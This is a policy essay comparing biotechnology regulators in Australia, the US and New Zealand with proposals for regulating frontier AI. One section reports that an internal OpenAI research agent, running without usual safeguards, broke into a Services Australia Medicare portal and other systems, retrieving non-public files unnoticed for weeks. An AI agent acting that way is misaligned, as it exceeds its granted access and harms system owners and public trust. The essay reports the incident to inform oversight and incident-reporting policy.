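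Much of the checking happens after an experiment is over. At the start of 2024–25, licences covered 31 field trial sites, but trials were still running on only eight. At the other 23, the licence holder had harvested the crop and had to keep checking for modified plants growing from fallen seed. OGTR reports that its staff inspected 13 sites that year, along with 128 certified laboratories and other contained facilities, four of them at the highest containment level.

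If inspectors find a problem, the Regulator can order the licence holder to fix it. If the holder refuses, the Regulator can pay someone else to do the work and recover the cost from the holder. It can also suspend or cancel the licence, normally after giving notice. Breaking a licence condition knowingly or recklessly is a crime. The heaviest penalty, for a breach that causes or is likely to cause significant damage, is five years in prison or a fine, which at 2025 rates was $660,000 for a person and $3.3 million for a company.

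### Good compliance or light enforcement

The office received 98 reports of possible non-compliance in 2024–25, up from 66 the year before. It found non-compliance under nine licences, and its inspectors saw no harm and little or no added risk in any of these cases. Monsanto reported eight modified canola plants flowering on an old trial site. CSIRO moved freezers holding modified henipaviruses, a group that includes the deadly Hendra and Nipah viruses, between two top-security laboratories without notifying the office before or after. At the University of Queensland, untrained people handled organisms from a project on tick toxins, and the university could not produce a record of how it had disposed of some of the organisms.

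The Regulator answered these findings with reminders, and the organisations retrained staff or rewrote their procedures. Monsanto had to inspect its site more often and send only senior staff to do it. The OGTR calls its approach "cooperative compliance", and no biosafety committee has ever been prosecuted.

On a favourable reading, the system works. Monsanto, CSIRO and the University of Queensland all reported themselves, which they might not have done if they had expected a fine. Most of the faults were late paperwork and would have been hard to prosecute.

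The record can also be read less favourably, because the office does not count non-compliance as a breach of a licence until an investigation proves it. According to OGTR's *Quarterly activities report for October December 2024* (2025), the office began no investigations in those months, and its reports for January to March and April to June 2025 list none either. A regulator that rarely investigates will rarely find a breach, so a clean record is weak evidence of compliance. Novotech, which runs clinical trials, appears twice among the nine licences for reporting late. The office reminded it both times and once also told it to update its procedures.

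The inspections are better evidence than the self-reports because the holder does not choose what inspectors find. Inspectors found faults in 18 of the 128 facilities (14%), mostly in work practices and the state of the building. These look like ordinary sloppiness, and the gentle response seems about right for laboratories doing mostly low-risk work. That response is untested on a company with a strong commercial reason to hide something. *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, argues that persuasion works best when everyone knows the regulator can and will escalate. An AI authority that copied Australia's gentle approach would need to show early on that it was also willing to use the tougher measures, and a second late report would be a good time to do so.

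### Rice in 2006 and wheat in 2013

Escapes in the United States have cost much more. Aventis CropScience, which Bayer bought in 2002, field-tested a herbicide-tolerant rice called LL601 between 1998 and 2001 and never applied to sell it. Early in 2006 Riceland Foods, a farmers' cooperative in Arkansas, found traces of modified rice in its long-grain crop. Bayer told the government on 31 July, and the agriculture secretary announced the discovery on 18 August. The country normally exported about half its rice crop. Japan stopped buying American long-grain rice, the EU demanded proof that shipments were free of LL601, and rice futures fell within days.

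The Department of Agriculture had no practical way to recover the rice, which was already in seed stocks and grain bins. In November the department approved LL601 instead, on the ground that it resembled two rices already cleared. Investigators spent more than a year on the case without establishing how the rice had got out, and the department took no action against Bayer. The farmers sued, and in 2011 Bayer agreed to pay up to $750 million to settle with about 11,000 of them. For comparison, Scotts paid the department $500,000, the legal maximum, in 2007 after a modified golf-course grass spread from a trial in Oregon.

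In spring 2013 an Oregon farmer sprayed a fallow field with the weedkiller glyphosate and some wheat survived. He sent plants to Oregon State University, and in May the US Department of Agriculture confirmed that they were a genetically modified wheat that Monsanto had tested in 16 states between 1998 and 2005 but never sold. The last authorised trial in Oregon had ended twelve years earlier. Japan and South Korea suspended some purchases for about two months. Investigators interviewed 291 people, found no sign of the modified wheat in commercial grain, and closed the Oregon case in September 2014 without learning how the wheat had got into the field. Monsanto paid about $2.4 million to settle with growers. The department responded mainly by requiring a full permit for every trial of modified wheat from 2016.

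A cooperative found the LL601 rice by testing its own grain, and a farmer found the wheat when it survived herbicide. Neither the regulator nor the developer detected either escape. Both crops were probably safe to eat, so the damage was to markets, as it had been in 2000, when maize approved only for animal feed turned up in food. Courts could estimate the losses because rice and wheat are traded on open markets. If LL601 had been poisonous, a settlement five years later would have come too late to protect the people who ate it.

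### Marsh v Baxter

The rice and wheat had no approval, but an Australian case shows who pays when an approved crop spreads. In 2010, the first year Western Australia let farmers grow genetically modified canola commercially, Michael Baxter planted some at Kojonup, next to Steve Marsh's organic farm. Baxter cut the canola and left it in rows to dry, and the wind blew some of it onto Marsh's land. Marsh grew cereals and kept sheep, so the canola could not cross with anything he sold, but his certifier still withdrew organic status from about 70% of the farm.

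Marsh sued for negligence and nuisance, and the two sides agreed that his loss was $85,000. The Supreme Court of Western Australia dismissed the claim in 2014. The judge held that Baxter had grown a lawful crop and harvested it in an ordinary way, and that the certifier had misapplied its own standards. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision by two to one in 2015, and the High Court declined to hear the case in 2016. Marsh also faced a bill of about $800,000 for Baxter's legal costs.

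In the courts' defence, a farmer cannot be expected to accommodate every standard a neighbour adopts, and this certifier's standard was unusually strict.

The result leaves a gap, because the Regulator could not consider economic losses like Marsh's when it approved the canola, yet its approval helped to make growing it an ordinary use of land. Germany, by contrast, makes growers of modified crops liable for their neighbours' losses even when they have followed every rule. An AI statute should settle in advance whether a licence protects a developer from liability, since a developer sued over a licensed model will argue that the licence shows it took reasonable care. Parliament could say that a licence is no defence to a claim for damages. Such liability would be a heavy burden for a farmer, but a company that spends billions of dollars on models can buy insurance.

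### The Medicare portal

The AI case that prompted Australia's plans began at about 4 am on 19 June 2026 (18 June in the United States). OpenAI was running an agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health statistics agency. It then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website run by Services Australia, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) cites a *Guardian* report that the agent also accessed three other systems.

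Nobody at OpenAI noticed the breach at the time. Its security team had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia's inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff opened the message a day and a half later and confirmed the weakness in the website on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the email.

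| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had not documented the breach | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI knew but had not told Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| The news had not reached the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

Ministers complained mostly about the 29 days, and OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologised for both the access and the company's response. The 29 days mattered because the website was still vulnerable. Stanciuc's *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (2026) reports that Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, says AI has cut the time needed to exploit a software flaw from about two and a half years to about ten hours. But the longest delay came before OpenAI discovered the access. A rule requiring it to report within 72 hours of discovery would have cut the total from 92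 days to 66. To cut it further, a regulator would also have to require developers to monitor their agents while they run, and the government would need a staffed contact point instead of a public inbox.

### The 18 recommendations

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led a review of the incident. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* judged the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also criticised the government's procedures, which officials had designed for malicious attacks and which did not help them recognise a new kind of incident. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations in November.

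The review recommended that the government exchange staff with frontier developers and encourage them to set up research in Australia, partly to gain leverage over them. The exchanges would teach officials a lot, but they carry the same risk of capture as embedded evaluators. The review also wanted agencies to share information faster and the AI Safety Institute to work more closely with the cyber agencies.

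Its third recommendation was that the government consider compulsory reporting, with deadlines, of incidents that include "misaligned behaviour", meaning conduct that conflicts with the developer's intentions. The fourth was to explore protections for companies that promptly report incidents and near misses. Australia already limits how officials can use information that companies volunteer about cyberattacks. In American aviation, a pilot who reports a rule violation within ten days normally escapes a penalty, unless the violation was deliberate or criminal. The same exception seems right for AI. The authority should not use a prompt report as evidence against the company, but should be able to punish conduct that it can prove by other means.

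In its eighth recommendation, the review asked officials to consider a criminal offence for a company whose model does harm and which "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Existing hacking offences generally depend on what a person knew or intended, and here no person chose to enter the website. The Associated Press reported that it was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law. Australia has had an offence of the proposed type for foreign bribery since 2024, and a company can defend itself by proving that it had adequate procedures. This approach is attractive for AI because the company has to produce the evidence about its safeguards, which outsiders could hardly obtain.

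Accepting a recommendation to consider a measure commits a government to little. By 20 November the Australian government had set no penalty amounts or legislative timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026), and no change to the criminal law was in force.

### Reporting laws in three American states

| Law | Main duty after release | Applies from |
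|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Report a critical safety incident within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Undergo an independent audit every year | 2028 |

Counting from 12 August, California's deadline would have fallen on 27 August and New York's on 15 August, so OpenAI's email would have missed both. But the Medicare breach probably would not have counted under California's law. The law defines a critical safety incident as death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its own developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. An agent that copies files from a foreign government's website fits none of these well. The reports also go to state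 officials, who have no duty to pass them to the Australian government.

The Australian review's wording is broader and would cover the case, but it would also bring in too many reports. A developer that runs billions of tests will see many small misbehaviours, and Australia's gene regulator needed a trained team to assess 98 reports in a year. An AI authority could ask for immediate notice whenever a model enters someone else's system without permission, and a monthly summary of misbehaviour that stayed inside the company.

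Illinois's audits address the 54 days better than a reporting deadline does, because an auditor can ask whether anyone reads the agents' logs. But the audits are yearly, so a company could pass one and let its monitoring lapse the following month.

### Copies that nobody can recall

Monsanto's genetically modified wheat turned up twelve years after its last authorised trial in Oregon. AI model weights are harder to get rid of. Seed eventually dies if nobody replants it, and officials can run a genetic test on a suspicious plant, but a copied file does not decay, and nobody can search every private computer for it. Cancelling a developer's licence after it has published weights would stop its next release, but every existing copy would still work.

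Publication also leaves the developer unable to report incidents, because it has no records of what strangers do with the model on their own machines. OpenAI eventually found the Medicare breach because it had records of what its agent did. A victim may never learn which model an attacker used, whereas Marsh knew whose canola had blown onto his land. Incident reports, licence conditions and damages are all much weaker after publication, so nearly all the protection has to come before it. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists stronger safeguards for irreversible release among the gaps in British oversight, alongside compulsory incident reporting and a power to stop.

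This is a reason for an authority to require a separate permission before a developer publishes the weights of a highly capable model. Testers should examine the model with its safeguards removed, because attackers will use that version. The developer should also have run the model on its own servers long enough for failures to surface. OpenAI needed nearly eight weeks to document one serious breach even with complete records, so a two-week trial would be too short.

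Open weights let independent scientists study a model without asking the company's permission, and most models are not dangerous enough to justify a delay. The extra permission should therefore apply only where tests show a capability that could do severe harm. A developer that wrongly holds back a harmless model can publish it a few months later, but it cannot undo the release of a dangerous one.

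## One regulator or several in gene technology

The rice and wheat escapes happened in the United States, which has never had a dedicated gene technology regulator. In 1986 the US government left modified organisms to the agencies that already oversaw food, farming and pesticides. Australia set up a dedicated regulator fifteen years later. The escapes are weaker evidence for Australia's choice than they seem, because many of the American troubles came from applying old laws to organisms they did not fit, which was often a bigger problem than having several agencies.

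### How the American agencies divided the work

In spring 1984 a White House working group began reviewing whether the laws on ordinary crops, drugs and pesticides were adequate for genetically engineered products. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986) reports that the group found them mostly adequate. Existing laws could protect the public sooner than new legislation, and companies already knew them. The group also saw no practical way to write one law for products with such different uses, and wanted to avoid holding back "an infant industry". The Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology's *Guide to U.S. Regulation of Genetically Modified Food and Agricultural Biotechnology Products* says the policy assumed that genetic engineering posed no special risks of its own.

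| Product | Main agency | Law it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Crop plants | Department of Agriculture | Plant pest and quarantine laws |
| Pesticides, including any that a plant makes itself | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act |
| Food, and drugs for people and animals | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act |
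| Microbes for industry | EPA | Toxic Substances Control Act |

When a product fell under more than one agency, the framework usually named a lead agency, and the agencies agreed to let each other's scientists join their reviews. Working out which agency was responsible could still be laborious. A bacterium with genes from another genus went to the EPA. If the added genes came from a disease-causing member of the same genus, the bacterium went to the Department of Agriculture for farm uses and to the EPA for anything else. If they came from a harmless member of the genus, the EPA asked only for a report.

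The legal scholar Valerie Fogleman (1987) argued in *Regulating Science* that the old laws were a poor fit from the start because Congress had designed them for finished products, not research. The Toxic Substances Control Act covered "chemical substances", which might not include a living organism, and the plant pest law applied only to organisms that harmed plants. The EPA later regulated microbes as chemicals, but the plant pest law caused more lasting trouble because developers could avoid it by leaving plant pests out of their methods.

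### Maize for cattle in taco shells

StarLink maize made Cry9C, a bacterial protein that kills caterpillars. Like many food allergens, the protein broke down slowly in heat and in simulated stomach fluid, so in 1998 the EPA approved the maize for animal feed and industrial use but not for food. By 2000 StarLink belonged to Aventis CropScience, whose experimental rice later escaped.

Farmers were supposed to keep StarLink out of food by selling it only to feed and industrial buyers and leaving a buffer strip around each field. But maize pollen travels on the wind, and American grain stores mix the harvests of many farms. In September 2000 a coalition of campaign groups announced that a laboratory had found StarLink DNA in taco shells. Kraft recalled the shells, and food companies eventually withdrew about 300 products, although farmers had planted StarLink on less than 0.5% of US maize land.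 The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention tested blood from 17 people who had reported reactions and found no sign that Cry9C had caused them.

Each agency had done roughly what its law required. The Department of Agriculture had already released the plant from its controls. The FDA could remove food containing an unapproved pesticide from sale, but it did not routinely test for this one. The EPA had set the restriction and relied on the company to make farmers follow it, so nobody in government was checking the grain after harvest.

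A single regulator might have noticed that gap. But StarLink is weaker evidence against divided oversight than it first appears, because one agency made the underlying decision. The EPA both approves pesticides and sets their limits in food, as EPA's *Regulatory Framework* explains. It approved StarLink for cattle feed but not human food, although the grain trade could not keep the two separate. A dedicated regulator could have made the same mistake. Afterwards the EPA stopped approving crops for feed alone.

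### A salmon reviewed as a drug

AquaBounty's AquAdvantage salmon carries a growth hormone gene from one species of salmon and a genetic switch from another fish, the ocean pout, that keeps the gene active all year. The salmon reaches market size in roughly half the usual time. AquaBounty opened its file with the FDA in 1995, and the agency approved the fish in November 2015.

The 1986 framework had named the Department of Agriculture as lead agency for modified animals, with the FDA involved when people might eat them. The FDA claimed authority over the salmon by reasoning that the inserted DNA was a drug, since it changed how the animal's body worked. It did not publish guidance explaining this view until January 2009, after the company had been dealing with the agency for more than thirteen years.

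The FDA's review of the salmon was odd because it followed drug law. That law requires proof that a drug works, so the FDA had to check that the salmon grew faster. The law also keeps applications confidential, so the public learned little until a hearing in September 2010. Critics worried most that the fish might escape and harm wild salmon, a risk that a food and drug agency has no great expertise in judging. The FDA addressed it by requiring the company to produce sterile females and raise them in tanks on land.

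The delay continued after approval because Congress blocked imports of the fish until the FDA had settled how sellers should label it, which took until 2019. In November 2020 a federal judge ruled that the agency had not properly examined what would happen if the salmon escaped and established itself, but he left the approval in force. Americans could buy the fish from 2021, and AquaBounty stopped farming it in December 2024.

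A dedicated regulator would have started with a law that named the decision-maker and put escape at the centre of the assessment, though the salmon would still have had opponents in Congress and the company was often short of money. It was also unclear which agency should regulate Oxitec's mosquitoes. The FDA spent years reviewing an earlier strain as an animal drug for a trial in Florida, then decided in 2017 that an insect released to shrink a mosquito population was a pesticide. The EPA took over and permitted a trial of a newer strain in 2020.

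### What the auditors found

The Department of Agriculture's inspector general reported in December 2005 that the department lacked basic information about the field trials it had approved, including where some of the crops were growing and what happened to them after the trials. The department had failed at its own job, and more coordination with other agencies would not have fixed that.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the whole framework in 2008. It counted six known unauthorised releases of modified crops since 2000 and found no evidence that they had harmed anyone's health, though some had cost farmers export sales. It also found that the three agencies had no joint programme for monitoring modified crops after they went on sale, and recommended that they develop one. Australia's Regulator would find such a programme easier to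 run, because licence holders still have duties to the Regulator after the sale.

In *Building on 30 Years of Experience to Prepare for the Future* (2016), the White House admitted that the system could be hard to follow, especially for small companies. The year before, it had asked the three agencies to clarify who did what. In 2017 a National Academies committee was more worried about capacity. It expected so many new kinds of product over the next five to ten years that they could overwhelm the agencies, and thought that some might not clearly fall under any existing law.

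### The 2020 plant rule and its end

The Department of Agriculture tried to fix its part of the framework. Its Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) had amended the original 1987 plant rules six times by 2005 but did not completely revise them until 2020 (APHIS, 2026). *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) dates full implementation to October 2021, so the new rule was fully in force for only about three years.

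The National Family Farm Coalition and other public-interest groups sued in 2021, according to Bloomberg Law's *Genetically Engineered Organism Rule Gets Struck Down by Court* (2024), and on 2 December 2024 Judge James Donato ruled that the department had acted arbitrarily. Informa Markets' *New court ruling overturns USDA rule on genetic engineering in plants* quotes his main criticisms. APHIS had said for more than a decade that it should use its separate noxious-weed powers when regulating modified plants, then did the opposite without explaining why. It had also ignored scientific evidence against the premise of its exemption for edits that conventional breeding could achieve. By the time of the ruling, at least 99 modified plants had already been exempted.

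Plants cleared under the 2020 rule kept their status after a court vacated it. According to APHIS's *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*, the agency's earlier responses and permits remained valid, and it restarted its old procedures in stages between January and March 2025. A company whose plant had been cleared under the 2020 rule therefore had an advantage over a rival that applied later with a similar plant.

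In May 2026 the department asked for advice on how it should regulate modified organisms in future. *USDA Seeks Comments on a Future Regulatory Framework for Modified Organisms*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, interprets the questions as a possible sign that the department will stop distinguishing engineered organisms from conventional ones and handle both under its general plant pest rules. In *Request for information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026), the Weed Science Society of America opposed a hasty change and recommended that specialist oversight continue until the department's general plant protection staff had a framework as transparent and scientific as that of its biotechnology unit. So although the United States chose not to create a gene technology regulator, one of its departments has built up a small specialist office that some scientists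 do not want to lose.

The restored system still works, but slowly. In September 2026 APHIS deregulated Darling 54, an American chestnut, according to ISAAA's *USDA APHIS Deregulates Engineered American Chestnut for Blight Tolerance* (2026). The State University of New York had engineered the tree to tolerate the fungus that nearly wiped out the species, and had applied more than six years earlier. The decision covers only APHIS's own rules. The EPA also regulates the tree because of its defence against the fungus, and the FDA does because people eat chestnuts.

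### The case for the American approach

The framework has let American farmers adopt genetically modified crops, which now make up more than 90% of the country's maize, soybeans and cotton. The National Academies' 2016 review was reassuring about such crops as food. The agencies also knew their subjects. The FDA took only about five months to review human insulin made by modified bacteria, which it approved in 1982, because it already knew how to judge insulin. The EPA knew how insects become resistant to pesticides and used its pesticide powers to require refuges. A new regulator would have had to hire or borrow these experts.

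Speed was also a fair argument for using existing American agencies in 1986. They could use their powers at once, while Australia relied on voluntary oversight by an advisory committee until its Act took effect in 2001. American agencies can change their rules without Congress, although a court can undo the change, as happened with the 2020 revision.

Almost all Australian cotton is also genetically modified, so having a dedicated regulator did not stop growers there from adopting a crop they wanted. The adoption figures are therefore weaker evidence than they seem.

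### Australia's regulator has company

Monsanto's Bollgard II cotton shows that several Australian bodies can deal with one crop. The company added two bacterial genes whose proteins kill caterpillars that eat cotton. In 2002 the Gene Technology Regulator licensed commercial planting, but only south of latitude 22 degrees south, because cotton protected from insects might have spread as a weed in the tropical north. It allowed northern planting in 2006, after there was more evidence.

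Cotton is also a food crop, since its seeds yield cooking oil. Food Standards Australia New Zealand had to assess the oil and the short seed fibres before anyone could sell them as food. The pesticides regulator, now called the Australian Pesticides and Veterinary Medicines Authority, treated the added genes and their proteins as an insecticide, registered them, and required growers to plant refuges. Imported seed needed a permit from the agriculture department. The medicines regulator had no product to approve, though the Gene Technology Regulator must consult it on every release.

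Three regulators therefore considered whether the same two proteins might poison people, and two of them considered harm to insects other than pests. The overlap costs companies money, but the reviews differ. The food regulator assesses the risk to somebody who eats the oil every day, while the Gene Technology Regulator assesses the risk to a worker handling the plant or a bird eating the seed. The pesticides regulator can also act on problems that build up over years of use across a whole district, such as resistance in caterpillars.

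Separate approvals also make an Australian StarLink possible. The Gene Technology Act does not require food approval before a crop is licensed for growing, so the Regulator could license a crop that is not approved as food. Companies usually avoid the problem by applying for both at about the same time, and the purple tomato was approved as food before it was licensed.

The 2018 review of the scheme left this division of work in place. It kept the wide process trigger and proposed sorting projects more finely by risk, which would reduce the Gene Technology Regulator's own demands on low-risk products. Later amendments have not merged the three approvals. The most important cut to duplicate checks came earlier, in 2011, when trials of modified cells stopped needing the Regulator's licence. Coordination has become a little harder because the food regulator adopted a new definition of genetic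 modification in 2025 that differs from the Gene Technology Regulator's.

Having one national regulator also required more than one law. Yusoff describes a scheme that combines the federal Act with an intergovernmental agreement and matching state and territory laws. Changing the scheme therefore requires agreement among many governments, which helps explain why reforms that reviewers recommended in 2018 were still unfinished in 2026.

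### New Zealand's unfinished move

New Zealand regulates genetically modified organisms through a general hazards agency, the Environmental Protection Authority. The agency applies the Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Act 1996, which also covers toxic chemicals and newly imported species. *Political parties negotiate on controversial Gene Technology Bill, as progress stalls* (Steele, 2026) describes the result as an effective ban of nearly thirty years on using gene technology outside the laboratory. New Zealanders can still eat imported modified food because they share a food regulator with Australia.

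A general authority can be much stricter than a dedicated one. New Zealand's law, for example, set demanding tests for release, and few developers tried to meet them.

New Zealand's government introduced a Gene Technology Bill in December 2024. In *Gene technology regulation*, the business ministry, MBIE, promised a regulator "like Australia". It would have made independent decisions from inside the Environmental Protection Authority, giving the country a dedicated official without a wholly separate agency. The Opportunity Party, a small centrist party, said in its *Gene Technology Policy* that the bill was modelled on Australia's 2000 Act but lacked a clear duty to protect people and the environment. It also objected that the bill had no rules on liability for contamination and left risk settings to secondary legislation. The objection about the duty to protect is the strongest, because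 the bill's stated purpose is "to enable the safe use" of the technology (New Zealand Parliament, *Gene Technology Bill*, 2026), a weaker commitment than the single protective aim that Powles and Yusoff admire in the Australian Act. Letting ministers adjust the details by regulation, however, has served Australia fairly well.

About 15,000 people made submissions on the bill, and most opposed it. The Spinoff's *Divided over DNA* reports that a parliamentary committee backed changes in October 2025 that would have made the regulator more independent and transparent. RNZ's *NZ First to withhold support for Gene Tech bill* (2025) reports that New Zealand First, one of the three governing parties, accepted those changes but refused to vote for the bill without further major changes. Act, another governing party, wanted to scrap a proposed Māori advisory committee. Labour, in opposition, complained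 that the bill bundled popular uses, such as medical research, with riskier outdoor uses.

The bill was still waiting for its second reading in August 2026. News Wire's *Parliament rises for the 2026 election with 60 bills unfinished* (2026) does not list it among the bills Parliament passed in its last week. All unfinished business lapsed when Parliament dissolved on 1 October, though the new Parliament can vote to revive it (News Wire, *Nine sitting days left and about 100 bills still waiting in Parliament*, 2026).

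The bill's prospects are poor. The governing parties won 65 of 130 seats in the November election (MacManus, 2026, *The final 2026 election results are in, but who actually won?*), and the prime minister needs the Opportunity Party's support to stay in power (Reuters, 2026, *New Zealand's ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count*). The Opportunity Party wants the bill withdrawn and a citizens' assembly to consider the subject. But it favours a modern, risk-based law, and Labour agrees that the present rules are outdated, so New Zealand may still get a dedicated regulator through a different bill.

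### What a few countries can show

These countries differ too much for their records to show whether one regulator is better than several. In 2019 American farmers planted about 71.5 million hectares of modified crops and Australian farmers about 0.6 million. With over a hundred times the area, the United States would have had more escapes under any system. It also exports far more grain, so each escape costs more and attracts more attention. Countries where the public already distrusts a technology are also more likely to set up a strict, dedicated regulator, so it is hard to tell what the regulator itself achieved.

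Comparing how two systems handled the same product helps only a little. The purple tomato took about two years to get through the Department of Agriculture and the FDA, and about eight months to get a licence from Australia's Regulator. But the Australian assessors went second and could use American evidence, so the difference is a poor measure of either system's speed.

The cases more firmly support a narrower conclusion, that a purpose-built law makes it clear from the outset that somebody is responsible for a new kind of organism, including research on it before there is a product to sell. The salmon and the Florida mosquito were delayed for years partly because no law did this. A dedicated agency is one way to apply such a law, but New Zealand's bill would have applied one from within an existing authority. Congress could also have passed a new law in 1986 and had the EPA enforce it.

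Product expertise belongs with the sector regulators, and Australia left it there. Its Gene Technology Regulator covers the organism, while other bodies assess the food, medicine or insecticide that comes from it. Companies pay for some repeated work under this arrangement, and gaps between regulators remain, as growers worried about canola exports discovered. The American experience suggests that the gaps are worse when no agency is responsible for looking for them.

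## One regulator or several for frontier AI

American officials took years to settle who should review a fast-growing, genetically engineered salmon, because no law had named an agency for it. A frontier AI model is harder to assign to one regulator, because hospitals, banks and criminals may all use it at the same time, and its developer may have used it privately for months beforehand. Governments are choosing among four designs: a dedicated authority, existing regulators, an industry-funded standards body, and a frontier authority working alongside sector regulators.

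### A dedicated authority

Australia opted for a dedicated authority on 10 November 2026, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a regulator for frontier AI companies. Its standards would apply to every such company that wants to operate in the country, according to The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* (2026). So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, lists six duties. A company would have to:

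- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- identify and reduce the major risks of its models
- tell the government about incidents
- let independent evaluators assess its models
- publish a safety and security framework and keep it up to date
- follow the standards as they change with the technology

The duty to keep security controls during development matters most because it applies before a model has any customers. The duty to follow changing standards is the most unusual, since companies would be accepting rules that nobody has written yet. This is uncomfortable for them but probably unavoidable when the technology changes faster than Parliament legislates.

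Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) describes Australia's planned AI body as a "targeted regulator". White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, adds that it would work with the AI Safety Institute on technical oversight, and that ministers want closer cooperation among the cyber-security agencies. The regulator's job is therefore fairly narrow, but the bill may be broader. According to So, the developers' duties would be part of a law on AI standards that also covers copyright and renewable energy for data centres. New Zealand's gene technology bill met difficulties partly because it combined popular measures with disputed ones, and a dispute over songwriters' royalties could delay Australia's security rules in the same way.

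A new Office of AI in the prime minister's department is drafting the wider standards, and in July the government expected to introduce them to Parliament in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. The safety duties announced in November had no date of their own, and EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports no published estimate of compliance costs.

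Parliament broadly agrees with the government. *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026) reports that both houses set up a joint committee on AI on 20 August. The committee's final report, published in November, made more than 40 recommendations. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reports that they include an AI safety regulator and a new parliamentary committee to monitor the technology. The parliamentary committee is the more original idea. It could hear the objections about jobs and copyright that a safety regulator has to turn away.

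Britain's AI Security Institute examines models that companies choose to share, and in November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for a separate regulator. Several of the ten gaps it identified concern the period before a model reaches customers. The government has no statutory right to see a model, and there is no independent verification of companies' safety claims and no controls on training or on use inside the company. UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) reports that in October the committee questioned former OpenAI and Anthropic employees about the safety concerns that led them to leave, then put their evidence to the companies.

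If a research institute, rather than the regulator, tests models, engineers may admit doubts that they would hide from a regulator that can fine their employer. A regulator that ran all the tests would also be judging its own work whenever a model it had passed went wrong. The drawback of separating the two is delay, since the testers would have to persuade the regulator before it acted.

Another committee of the British Parliament wants a new AI regulator for a quite different job. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many bodies deal with some AI harms but none coordinates them, and that developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. Its proposed regulator would protect people from uses such as secret face recognition and the profiling of prisoners. The two committees made their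 proposals within about nine weeks of each other. If the government gave both jobs to one body, that body would have the broad remit that has caused trouble elsewhere.

The risk of losing control of AI involves no user, and it fits existing British regulators worse than any other risk. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes an exchange in which Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, asked the prime minister about this danger. The prime minister read out a letter from the AI Security Institute, which warned that companies now use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development.

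Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who oversaw federal regulation in the Obama White House, sketches a dedicated US regulator in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026). He prefers five members to a single head because a group deliberates more and brings in more perspectives. The commission could investigate companies, demand regular reports, write rules, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. Sunstein leaves open whether it should license AI companies or take its funding from them. He suggests that it should generally weigh costs and benefits when it writes rules, which Australia's Gene Technology Regulator is not allowed to do when it assesses licence applications.

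### The regulators that already exist

In April 2026, Australia's government was still relying mainly on existing law. In November 2024, a Senate committee had recommended a dedicated law on high-risk uses of AI. Its *Final report* (Parliament of Australia, 2024) said the official list of such uses should include general-purpose models. In August 2025, the Productivity Commission instead urged ministers to pause work on mandatory guardrails until they had checked existing laws for gaps, and to write AI-specific rules only as a last resort.

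In its reply to the Senate, the Australian Government (2026) took a position close to the Commission's. It compared AI with electricity and the internet, and said established laws on privacy, consumer protection, workplace safety and discrimination would remain the foundation for regulating AI. The medicines regulator would continue to oversee AI in medical device software. The AI Safety Institute would get $29.8 million over four years but "will not be a regulator".

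The argument for relying on existing regulators is stronger than its reception after the Medicare breach suggested. A wrong dose harms a patient in the same way whether a tired doctor or software chose it, and the medicines regulator already knows which doses are dangerous. Existing regulators can also act now, as the American agencies could in 1986, whereas a new authority would first need legislation and staff. Rules that apply regardless of the technology are also fairer, because a bank owes its customers the same duties whether it uses a spreadsheet or an AI system.

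The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, has shown how quickly an existing regulator can act on AI without a new law. It reviewed these firms' use of AI in late 2025 and found that their security practices were struggling to keep up and that they relied too heavily on outside AI suppliers. By the end of April 2026, as the industry worried about Anthropic's Mythos model, APRA was threatening enforcement against firms with poor controls, according to Bloomberg Government's *Australia Regulator Threatens Enforcement for Poor AI Controls* (2026).

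The comparison with electricity suggests a slightly different arrangement, though. In Australia, some officials regulate the safety of wiring, while the medicines regulator handles the safety of electric heart monitors. Relying on sector regulators alone for AI would be like having no regulator for wiring.

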